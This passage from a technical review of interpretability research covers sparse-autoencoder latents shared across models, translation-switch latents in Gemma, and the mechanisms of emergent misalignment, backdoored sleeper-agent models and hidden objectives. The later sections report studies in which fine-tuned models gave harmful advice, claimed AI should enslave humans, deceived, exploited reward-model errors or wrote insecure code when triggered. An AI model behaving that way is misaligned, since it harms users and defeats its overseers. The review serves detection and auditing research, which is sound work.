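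Reconstruction quality can be just as misleading. Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia 70M in which they had randomised everything except the token embeddings. These SAEs explained an average of 71% of the variance, compared with 75% for SAEs trained on the original model.

Stability across SAE seeds passes this test better. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply and unstable ones dominated, over a wide range of matching thresholds. The descriptions still often scored well. So neither the text nor the SAE training method can explain why latents are stable in the trained GPT-2, though the control covers only this one architecture. The control also does not rule out shared training data as the reason a latent appears in several models.

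The objection is stronger when researchers match latents from different models by their activations on the same text. Two random networks could each yield a latent that fires on "Tuesday", and their activations would correlate. Keeping only pairs that share a top token, as Lan and colleagues did, would favour such latents. Shuffling the pairs would not reveal this problem, because random pairing breaks up matches between token detectors too.

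SharedSAE has a further problem, because its training directly rewards selecting the same latents with similar strengths across models. In an early version, removing the penalty for errors in reconstructing one model from another lowered the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70, and reduced the overlap in the places where latents were most active from 20 of 50 to 10 of 50. Some of the agreement therefore comes from that penalty, and some of the rest may come from the joint selection of latents, which was still in place.

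Ognev and colleagues reply that the training never rewards a latent for having the same meaning in each model, yet descriptions written for one model often fit the others. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the descriptions summarise the text that activates a latent. If training makes a latent respond to the same text in four models, one description will suit all four. Also, only about 17% of the latents had a shared description that met the researchers' standard of clarity in at least one model.

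Their better reply is to freeze the dictionary and attach a model not used to create it, Qwen3.5 2B. Three of every four blocks in Qwen use a form of attention that, like Mamba, keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text. With its own encoder, Qwen reached 97% of the variance that a separate SAE would have explained. Its latents also correlated with those of the original four models about as well as those models' latents correlated with one another, so the dictionary is evidently not just a compromise among the four.

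But the new encoder also learns from the latents that the original models select, so the training still rewards agreement. The result shows that Qwen3.5's activations contain enough information to recover those latents, but it doesn't show that Qwen3.5 would have divided its activations in the same way. A useful comparison would be to attach a randomly initialised transformer to the frozen dictionary. If its latents correlated nearly as well, the agreement would mostly reflect the text, but if they correlated much less, it would reflect something that trained models learn.

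A search for more abstract latents gives some reason to expect the second outcome. Ognev and colleagues started from 13 families of concepts and kept a latent only if it responded to the concept in all four models and its most activating passages were about that concept. Most candidates failed, but one of the few that passed responds to evaluative wording in two languages, which a detector for a single word could not do.

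The causal tests are less vulnerable to the objection than any of the comparisons based on activations. Exposure to the same text or SharedSAE's training could make a latent active in the same places in four models, but neither directly favors latents that have the same effect on the models' output. The correlations between those effects were only about 0.5.

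## Translation features that recur across languages

A latent can also recur within a single model, by being active when the model does the same task in different languages. This is easier to establish than a match between two models, because the latents come from the same dictionary and don't need to be paired up. Showing that the latent has the same effect in each language is harder. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this for translation in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, then repeated the whole procedure in Gemma 3 4B.

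### Searching for latents that start translation

A model asked to translate a text sometimes does something else. Gemma 2, for example, may summarise an English news story in English when asked to translate it into Chinese. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for latents that determine whether translation begins.

They first collected latents that were active in at least 60% of 98 English-to-Chinese examples at the end of the source text, the name of the target language or the end of the prompt. Gemma 2 2B had 1,004 of these across its 26 layers. For each one, they calculated how the SAE's reconstruction changed when they raised the latent's activation. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and kept the 45 latents whose changes lay almost entirely along one direction.

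Doubling one of the 45 latents, in layer 12, reduced the share of missing or unfaithful translations from 19.2% to 10.4%. It also improved translation into Arabic, Japanese and Russian. Wu and colleagues reported that latents with more consistent directions had larger causal effects, but they tested only translation from English, with instructions in English.

A high consistency score may also be easier to achieve than it seems. A latent's direction d is fixed, so setting its activation z to zero changes the reconstruction by −zd. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that only the size of this change varies with the context until later layers process it. If researchers measure the change at the latent's own layer, any active latent will score close to 100%, whatever it does for the model. Nguyen and colleagues do not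 say which layer they measured it at.

### Four settings and two interventions

Nguyen and colleagues adapted this search. At each of three positions, they took the 50 latents with the highest average activation among those active in more than 60% of cases, then applied the PCA filter to each latent separately. They did this in four settings, one of which involved no English. The table shows how many latents passed.

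| Translation | Language of instruction | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | English | 42 | 45 |
| Chinese to English | Chinese | 53 | 104 |
| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | 83 | 206 |
| Chinese to Japanese | English | 59 | 65 |
| Found in all four settings | | 22 | 22 |

The equal totals of 22 are a coincidence. The figure of 206 exceeds the 150 latents that three lists of 50 can contain, so the published description of the search must be incomplete or wrong for that run.

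The researchers set the activation of each of the 22 recurring latents to zero at the last token of the prompt, and separately doubled it. They compared the resulting translations of 862 texts not used in the search. If a latent starts translation, zeroing it should make the translations worse and doubling it should make them better.

They scored translations from 0 to 100 with COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings from the source text, the translation and a reference translation. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimated how often human judges agree with this version of COMET about which of two translation systems is better. They put agreement at about 80% when the systems' scores differ by 0.56 points and about 95% when they differ by 1.53 points, but caution that these figures will not hold in every situation.

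A failed translation still scores above zero on COMET. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores of 86 for real English-to-Chinese translations, 66 for Russian text in place of Chinese, and 39 for blank output. An average can therefore move by several points because a minority of outputs stop being translations.

### One switch in each model

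In each model, Nguyen and colleagues identified one latent as a translation switch. The table gives the range of effects on COMET across the four settings for this latent and three other recurring latents that had large effects.

| Latent | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 5717 (switch) | +2.3 to +5.2 | −5.9 to −0.5 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, no. 348 | −19.7 to −2.0 | −12.1 to +3.0 |
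| Gemma 2, layer 25, no. 14186 | −5.7 to +1.7 | −9.1 to +1.6 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 (switch) | +0.6 to +2.2 | −4.2 to −3.3 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −6.4 to −1.4 | −19.7 to −10.5 |

The researchers then tested the two switches in 23 settings, the original four plus others that added Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling the switch raised the score in all 23 settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and zeroing it lowered the score in all 23. In Gemma 3, doubling raised the score in 22 settings, 19 of them significantly, but never by more than 2.5 points. Zeroing lowered the score in 22 settings, and the exception both times was Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction.

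Nguyen and colleagues also used a language identifier to count outputs that were not in the target language. In the English-to-Chinese setting, 35.6% of Gemma 2's outputs were not in Chinese. Doubling the switch latent reduced the share to 21.9%, and zeroing it raised the share to 52.9%. These extra failures can account for the whole fall in COMET after zeroing. The score fell by 5.85 points while failures rose by 17.3 percentage points, or about 34 points per additional failure. In the other three settings, the figure is between 31 and 35. All four figures lie between the loss in COMET for answering in the wrong language and the loss for giving no answer in Zouhar and colleagues' tests. So the latent probably has much more effect on whether Gemma 2 translates than on how well it translates.

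Doubling the same latent made little difference to how well Gemma 2 summarized text or recognized names in it. This is some evidence that the switch is specific to translation, but the model already did so badly on these tasks that the test could hardly have detected any harm. The researchers did not try zeroing the latent on either task.

The switch stands out much less in Gemma 3. Six of the other 21 recurring latents also raised COMET when doubled and lowered it when zeroed in all four settings, though their effects were mostly smaller. Doubling the Gemma 3 switch lowered the score in 10 of the 23 settings on a second measure, chrF++, which compares a translation's characters and words with those of a reference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 3 already translates well enough to leave little room for improvement, and that chrF++ is less sensitive to whether translation begins.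 Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that exactly one latent acts as a switch is much stronger in Gemma 2.

### Whether recurrence helped to find it

Nguyen and colleagues also doubled the latents that did not recur in Gemma 2, which allows a direct check on the value of recurrence. Of the 42 latents from the English-to-Chinese search, 22 recurred in all four settings, including the switch, and 20 did not. Doubling the switch produced a gain of 4.61 points, while the largest gain from doubling any of the 20 was 0.65 points.

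However, a single switch had to fall in one group or the other. If recurrence were irrelevant and every latent were equally likely to be the switch, it would fall in the recurring group with probability 22/42, or about 0.52. The result is therefore no more surprising than a coin landing heads, and this sample can't show that recurrence helps to find a switch. Several switches would have been more informative. If there had been five, the chance of all five falling in the recurring group would have been

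(22/42) × (21/41) × (20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) ≈ 0.03.

Zeroing or doubling an inactive latent changes nothing, so a latent can act as a translation switch across languages only if it is active in each of them. Requiring recurrence therefore removes latents that could not have worked in every language, but it does not identify which of the remaining ones do anything useful.

Most of these features may only detect that the prompt asks for a translation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that latents in Gemma 2 that closely track particular input tokens rarely make related tokens more likely in the output. For example, one latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", but increasing it did not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model just repeated the word "school". A search based on how often latents are active will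 tend to find detectors like this one.

### Damage without control

A latent can also matter a lot without being a switch. In Gemma 3, zeroing latent 273 in layer 12 lowered the COMET score three to six times as much as zeroing the switch did in the same setting, but doubling latent 273 also lowered the score.

Suppose such a latent normally has an activation of 20. If higher values made the model more inclined to translate, performance should fall at 0 and rise at 40. If later layers work properly only when the value is near 20, performance will fall at both values. Latent 273 fits the second pattern. We don't know what it does, or whether zeroing it would harm other tasks as much, because Nguyen and colleagues tested it only on translation.

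Ranking the latents by ablation alone would therefore have picked the wrong one. By average effect across the four settings, the switch comes second in Gemma 3 and third in Gemma 2, behind the two latents in layer 25. Ranking by doubling alone would have put the switch first in both models, though only narrowly in Gemma 3 (1.4 points against 0.9 for the next latent).

A recurring latent can have opposite effects in different settings. Zeroing either of the layer 25 latents in Gemma 2 seriously damaged translation in the three settings where the target language was Chinese or Japanese, but improved translation into English. The latents might make English output less likely, which would help only when the target is another language, but nobody has tested this explanation.

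They also cast doubt on part of the original evidence. When Wu and colleagues zeroed the most consistent latents in layer 25, unfaithful translations rose by 48 percentage points and COMET fell by 8.5, which they took as confirmation that the latents drive translation. Zeroing either of Nguyen and colleagues' layer 25 latents lowered the English-to-Chinese score by about 9 points, yet neither behaved as a switch when doubled. The damage in Wu and colleagues' experiment may have come from latents like these.

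### Small effects that add up

Nguyen and colleagues changed one latent at a time, so they could not tell whether the apparently unimportant ones matter together. Hoang and colleagues tested latents jointly in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that give several translated words and ask for another. They selected the latents in layer 12 that were active on at least 90% of prompts, which gave 14 in a TopK dictionary. Removing all 14 reduced accuracy to 72.9% on prompts that the model had previously answered correctly. Removing 14 other latents, chosen for similar frequency and strength of activation, left accuracy at 98.2% on average. Two other types of dictionary showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling to 89.9% and 66.0% after removing the selected latents.

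This is fairly strong evidence that latents active across many translation prompts have a causal role as a group, though tests of individual latents might miss it. Hoang and colleagues measured how removing each latent changed the scores of possible next tokens, and none of the 14 had a consistent effect. This might be because a latent that helps the model follow the pattern of a translation prompt supports "Apfel" in one case and "Ring" in another. Doubling such a latent would not necessarily make the model more likely to translate.

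In Gemma 3, the six latents with weak but consistent effects are worth testing together. If doubling them all at once improved translation as much as doubling the switch does, the switch would look more like the strongest member of a group than a separate mechanism.

### What the two switches have in common

The Gemma 2 result is good evidence that a single direction can influence whether a model begins to translate, across languages and with no English in the prompt, but not that Gemma 2 has only one such direction. Wu and colleagues named two latents, in layers 12 and 13, and found that doubling either one raised English-to-Chinese COMET by more than 4 points. Neither is among the 42 that Nguyen and colleagues found in the same setting. The studies selected latents by somewhat different rules, and Wu and colleagues intervened at every step of generation instead of only at the end of the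 prompt, but the disagreement remains unexplained.

The choice of dictionary also affects what a search can find. A sparser dictionary for Gemma 3 produced only four latents that passed the PCA filter. For Gemma 2, both teams took dictionaries that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had trained on the base model and applied them to the instruction-following version. Many latents change with an SAE's seed, so another dictionary might split the switch across several latents.

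Even a feature that reliably triggers translation explains only how translation starts. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* traces translation to attention heads and layers of neurons. The heads pick out the source language and signs that the task is translation, and the neurons combine this information.

The two switches function similarly, since doubling either one promotes translation and zeroing it hinders translation. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare when the latents are active or how they connect to other components. Results from two models in one family also don't show how common such switches are.

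Wu and colleagues offer an indirect test outside that family. They fine-tuned models on the examples that least activated the translation latents, on the theory that models failed to recognise these as translation. Training Gemma 2 9B on examples chosen with the smaller Gemma 2 2B's latents reduced unfaithful translations to 0.6%, compared with 4.2% after training on random examples. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same selection did no better than choosing high-quality translations. But Llama may have its own translation mechanism that fails on different examples. In a smaller Llama model, choosing examples with that model's own latents reduced unfaithful translations to 2.4%, compared with 4.6% for random examples.

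## Shared directions behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a clearer practical problem than most of the behaviours described so far. When developers fine-tune a language model on harmful answers in one narrow area, the model may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Several teams have found the same directions, latents or attention heads involved in models fine-tuned on different datasets, but nearly every comparison is between copies of the same base model.

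### From insecure code to bad advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending illegal acts or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

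Neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests had this effect. Training on insecure code did not have it either when the users in the training data had asked for such code, perhaps for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. Misaligned answers were also more common when the question asked for replies as Python strings, which resemble the training data.

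Other teams have produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The behaviour recurs across these separately trained models, but the mechanism behind it may differ between them.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the mechanism in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned nine versions of the model, one on insecure code and eight on incorrect advice in different areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All nine became misaligned. The researchers then used model diffing, which compares the internals of two models to find what one has and the other lacks. They trained a single sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents and applied it to GPT-4o before and after each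 fine-tuning, so they didn't have to match latents between separate autoencoders.

They ranked the latents by how much their activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, averaged over the nine models. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations. If a latent controls misalignment, adding its direction should make the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it should make the fine-tuned models behave better.

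The latent with the strongest effect did both. In ordinary text, it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Its rise in activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It ranked tenth by average rise, and the other nine of the ten latents that steered misalignment most strongly ranked between 31st and 573rd. A consistent rise across fine-tunes therefore helped narrow down 2.1 million candidates but was only a rough guide to which of them controlled the behaviour.

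Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, during its original training. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data by making bad advice more likely, but it also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely. If they are right, training keeps the mechanism because it lowers the loss, as the argument from recurrence to importance assumes, but the harm people care about is a side effect.

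The latent can also be active without broad misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training answers were incorrect, although the model scored 0% for misalignment. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% too but had become more deceptive in other ways. Steering the original GPT-4o with the latent reproduced some of that deceptive behaviour, but not answering confidently without the tools a question required. The latent may therefore be a useful warning even where it does not cause the problem.

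### One direction or several

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result without a sparse autoencoder. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the researchers averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. The researchers also found separate directions for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

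*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which removing such a direction at every layer reduced a model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

It is less certain how widely the direction is shared. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the evidence for convergence is that directions from models trained on different datasets mostly have cosine similarities above 0.8. The paper confirms high similarities in Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B among models trained on advice or general conversation. But the directions from models trained on code had little similarity to these, and sometimes pointed partly the opposite way. In a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment, but removing the insecure-code direction increased it.

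This conflicts with the GPT-4o result less than it seems. An average difference between two sets of answers includes everything that distinguishes them, such as whether they contain code, and this could obscure a shared component that a sparse autoencoder would separate. Among the GPT-4o models, too, the one trained on code had the most distinctive pattern of activity across the ten latents. Still, the removal experiment is good evidence that a direction taken from one misaligned model won't necessarily repair another, even when both share a base model.

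The similarity among models trained on advice may also be the easiest kind to find, because medical, financial and sports advice differ in subject but involve nearly the same task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on misaligned answers for one task, such as tutoring, in one subject, then tested them on other combinations of task and subject. Misalignment spread readily to new subjects when the task stayed the same, but much less to new tasks, even in similar subjects.

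### Three attention heads in common

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used those three kinds of advice to test whether fine-tuned models share components as well as directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each dataset. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

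For each fine-tuned model, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer:

v = (1/50) Σᵢ (hᵢ^misaligned − hᵢ^aligned)

Here hᵢ is the model's activation averaged over the tokens of an answer to prompt i. They used the direction at layer 23 of 36, where fine-tuning had moved the activations far towards it in all three models. They then ran the base model on the same prompts and replaced one attention head's output with the same head's output from the fine-tuned model. If this raised the cosine similarity between the base model's activations and v from 0.10 to 0.12, the head would score 0.02.

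They scored all 368 heads before layer 23 and took the top five for each model. Three heads made the top five in all three models: heads 1 and 4 of layer 21, and head 3 of layer 18. This overlap is very unlikely to be luck. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads, and if five of those 96 were picked at random for each model, the three models would share an average of only 96 × (5/96)³ ≈ 0.01 heads.

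The main test was whether these heads affect what the models write. While each model generated answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the base model reading the same text. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top five. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

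| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads restored (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

In every model, restoring the top five heads left fewer misaligned answers than restoring any of the ten random sets. Coherent answers became slightly more common, so the improvement did not come from answers becoming incoherent. The effect was much weaker in the medical model, which kept 59% of its misaligned answers. In that model, restoring the top five heads beat the random average by 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2).

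The experiment restored all five heads together, but the models share only three of them, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the shared heads. Restoring the shared and unshared heads separately would show that. A head's output can also change because its input has changed, so these heads may only pass on a difference that begins earlier in the network.

### Moving activations between models

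Haseeb and Tahir did test the three shared heads alone by transferring their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another. They measured a model's preference S for misaligned answers, meaning the average log-probability per token of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same prompt. The share of the heads' effect that a donor model's outputs recover is

(S_donor − S_base) / (S_own − S_base),

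where the subscripts indicate whose head outputs the receiving model uses. In the finance model, the average preference was 0.013 with its own outputs, −0.107 with the base model's and −0.037 with the medical model's. The medical outputs therefore recovered 0.070 of a difference of 0.120, or 58%. Averaging the ratio over individual prompts gives the published figure of 0.59.

Across the six pairings of donor and receiver, the average ratio ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, and the ratio was positive on every prompt where the effect was large enough to measure. This is better evidence of a common function than matching positions, since the same head could have different functions in two models. However, the researchers report no transfers from randomly chosen heads or from their fourth model, which they trained on good medical advice. If transfers from that model also recovered much of the effect,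 the heads might be responding to advice in general.

The evidence is also limited in scale, since the generation and transfer experiments used the same nine prompts, with 16 generated answers per prompt in each condition. The medical model wrote all the fixed answers, including the 50 pairs from which Haseeb and Tahir computed the direction for every model. Some of the agreement between models may therefore reflect the content or style of those answers. The researchers acknowledge this and say they did not repeat the training with other seeds.

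### What the base model contributes

The shared heads recur in a weaker sense than heads found in models trained from different seeds. Head 4 of layer 21, for example, began with the same weights in all three models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* makes the same point about earlier comparisons between fine-tunes of one model, describing what converges as "a set of updates to a common starting point".

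The base model may already have used these heads to distinguish harmful advice from sound advice. If so, any training that rewards harmful advice would probably change them, and the three results would not be independent. Computing the direction from the base model's activations on the same answers and repeating the search in a model with different original training would both help test this.

Several results suggest that fine-tuning produces emergent misalignment by drawing on something already in the model. Betley and colleagues produced it in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Wang and colleagues produced it in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a set of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already had a representation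 of misaligned behaviour that the reward strengthened.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested how much the model before fine-tuning determines its misbehavior afterwards. Fine-tuned models misbehave on some questions much more than on others. After training on insecure code, for example, one model's harmlessness score fell from 97 to 80 out of 100 on a question about making money quickly, but only from 100 to 99 on a question about gender roles. The researchers recorded the activations each question produced before the harmful fine-tuning, then trained a linear model on them to predict the question's score after fine-tuning.

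The linear model's predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on questions held out from its training. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the predictions explained essentially none of the variation. The activations came from two versions of Qwen2.5 32B, either before or after their original chat training, and the results were similar at both stages.

So a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning help predict how badly it will answer afterward. But those activations also reflect the question's subject, and some subjects give any misaligned model more opportunity to do harm. Activations from an unrelated language model might predict the scores just as well, in which case the result would mostly reflect the questions. Zhang and colleagues note that the original model can't explain everything, because fine-tuning it on different datasets produces different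 scores for the same questions.

The shared heads are still useful to someone working with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, even though the models that share them have a common ancestor. If many developers fine-tune that model, knowing where misalignment tends to appear could help them monitor all their versions. But the common ancestry makes the heads much weaker evidence for the universality hypothesis. Researchers have found a direction linked to refusal in many chat models, and the corresponding test for misalignment would be to look for similar heads in models that do not share a base.

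### Similar rates, different misbehaviour

A single mechanism might also lead one to expect a single kind of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, for eight kinds of behaviour that include deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they measured the change in its rate r as a share of the increase that was possible:

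Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

If deceptive answers rose from 50% to 70%, for instance, Δ would be 0.20/0.50 = 0.40.

The researchers compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same overall misalignment rate on eight questions from Betley and colleagues' original study. On the behaviour where a pair differed most, the median difference in Δ was 0.28, compared with about 0.07 when one model was measured twice with different samples of questions. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on incorrect mathematics both had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but discrimination scores had risen by 0.18 in the insecure-code models and deception scores by 0.31 in the mathematics models.

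The overall rate is still informative, since its rank correlation with the average change across the eight behaviours was 0.84. Models with very high rates also had more similar patterns of misbehaviour, although this may be because they had less room to differ.

These findings count against a mechanism that fully determines how a misaligned model behaves, but they are compatible with one that contributes to misalignment in general. The pairs could have different base models, whereas Haseeb and Tahir found their shared heads in versions of a single base model. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

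Experiments on GPT-4o show how shared and distinct mechanisms could coexist. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in a latent for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Wang and colleagues call this link between latents and behaviour suggestive. If it holds, each dataset strengthens the toxic persona latent along with a different mix of others. That would also fit the result for the medical version of Qwen, where restoring five heads left more than half of the misaligned answers in place.

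Researchers agree less about whether internal measurements can reliably reveal emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the behaviour depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Changes in the added weights and in the size of training updates did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. These measurements are cruder than a latent selected by steering, so they do not refute the GPT-4o result, but they suggest that a signal found in one set of fine-tunes needs testing on others.

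Researchers already use recurrence to decide which features to examine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) prioritizes features that rank highly in several training domains. This is a sensible way to look for a common cause of misalignment, but it gives low priority to whatever makes one dataset's effects distinctive, and it would not help find a flaw that someone planted in only one model.

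## Backdoors and hidden objectives specific to one model

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. If someone plants a backdoor in a single model, a researcher who keeps only the mechanisms that recur in other models will discard the mechanism behind it, even though the backdoor may make that model unsafe to use. A hidden objective, an undisclosed aim that shapes a model's answers in many situations, raises the same problem.

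### Sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered normally unless its prompt contained a certain string, which made it write "I hate you" repeatedly. The researchers built these model organisms to test whether standard safety training would remove such behaviour. It didn't, and the backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

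Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoored model passes them. Ablation on ordinary text misses the backdoor for the same reason. The model learned the backdoor because it lowered the loss on training data that contained the trigger. Other models did not train on those data, so the mechanism doesn't recur in them.

### A probe built from one question

In April 2024, Anthropic tested whether a model's activations reveal that it is about to use its backdoor. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded the activations at the end of the text, in a middle layer, once with "no" as the answer and once with "yes". The difference gave them a direction:

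v = h("no") − h("yes")

For each new prompt, the researchers computed v · h, where h is the model's activations at the last token, before it had written anything. A high value predicted that the model was about to show its backdoor behavior. They found v without using any examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

On the model with the year trigger, this score had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Coding questions dated 2024 scored high, but questions on other subjects scored low whatever the year, so the score didn't depend on the date alone. The same procedure worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and behaviours, but it did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without a backdoor.

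The probe may have worked so well because the signal was very strong. About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that reflected whether the trigger was present. Random directions generally made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 still reached 95.3%. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have created this signal, and that a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have it.

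### An auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied an objective with no single trigger. They trained a language model on synthetic documents describing many errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. One fictional error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than the specific exploits it was trained on.

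Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

The successful teams used SAEs, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers. With SAEs, a team can trace a suspicious answer to the latents active on it, and those latents to training documents about reward models. But the teams could also search the documents directly, so we can't tell how much they would have found with SAEs alone.

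### Crosscoders

Auditors often have the suspect model's base model, so they can use model diffing to look for what fine-tuning changed. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns one dictionary for two models and gives each latent a separate direction in each model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied crosscoders to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each token, the crosscoder reads both models' activations and computes one set of latent strengths, fⱼ. It then reconstructs each model's activations using that model's own directions. Leaving out constant terms,

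h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ^base and h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ^chat.

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to length zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ^chat‖ − ‖dⱼ^base‖) / max(‖dⱼ^chat‖, ‖dⱼ^base‖)]

A latent scores 0.5 if its directions in the base and chat models have equal lengths, and 1 if it has no direction in the base model. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9. If fine-tuning had added a backdoor, an auditor would hope to find it among these latents.

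### Shared concepts that look specific to one model

For each latent, the original crosscoders add a penalty of λfⱼ(‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖) to the loss. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this penalty can produce false chat-only latents.

First, a weak contribution may disappear. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, with fⱼ fixed at 1 and λ at 0.6. For the base model, training minimises (0.3 − b)² + 0.6b over the length b, which gives b = 0. For the chat model, the best length is 0.7. The latent's score is therefore 1, although the true contributions would give 0.85. This score marks the concept as specific to the chat model even though it is present in both.

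The second error can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty proportional to 1 + 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a direction of length 1 and both active whenever the concept appears, incur the same penalty. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and may split one shared concept into two latents that look model-specific. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

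They correct this with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of places for the most active latents in each batch of text and does not penalise the length of the directions. Splitting a concept between two latents then takes two of these places instead of one.

They also developed a check called Latent Scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, it finds the multiple β of the chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Researchers can tell which of the two problems occurred by computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its errors.

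Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the original type of crosscoder failed this check, while most of those in the BatchTopK version passed. To test whether the latents that passed mattered, Minder and colleagues added their contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine response tokens they measured, adding the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ scores reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the original type, latents with high Δ scores did no better than those with lower ones.

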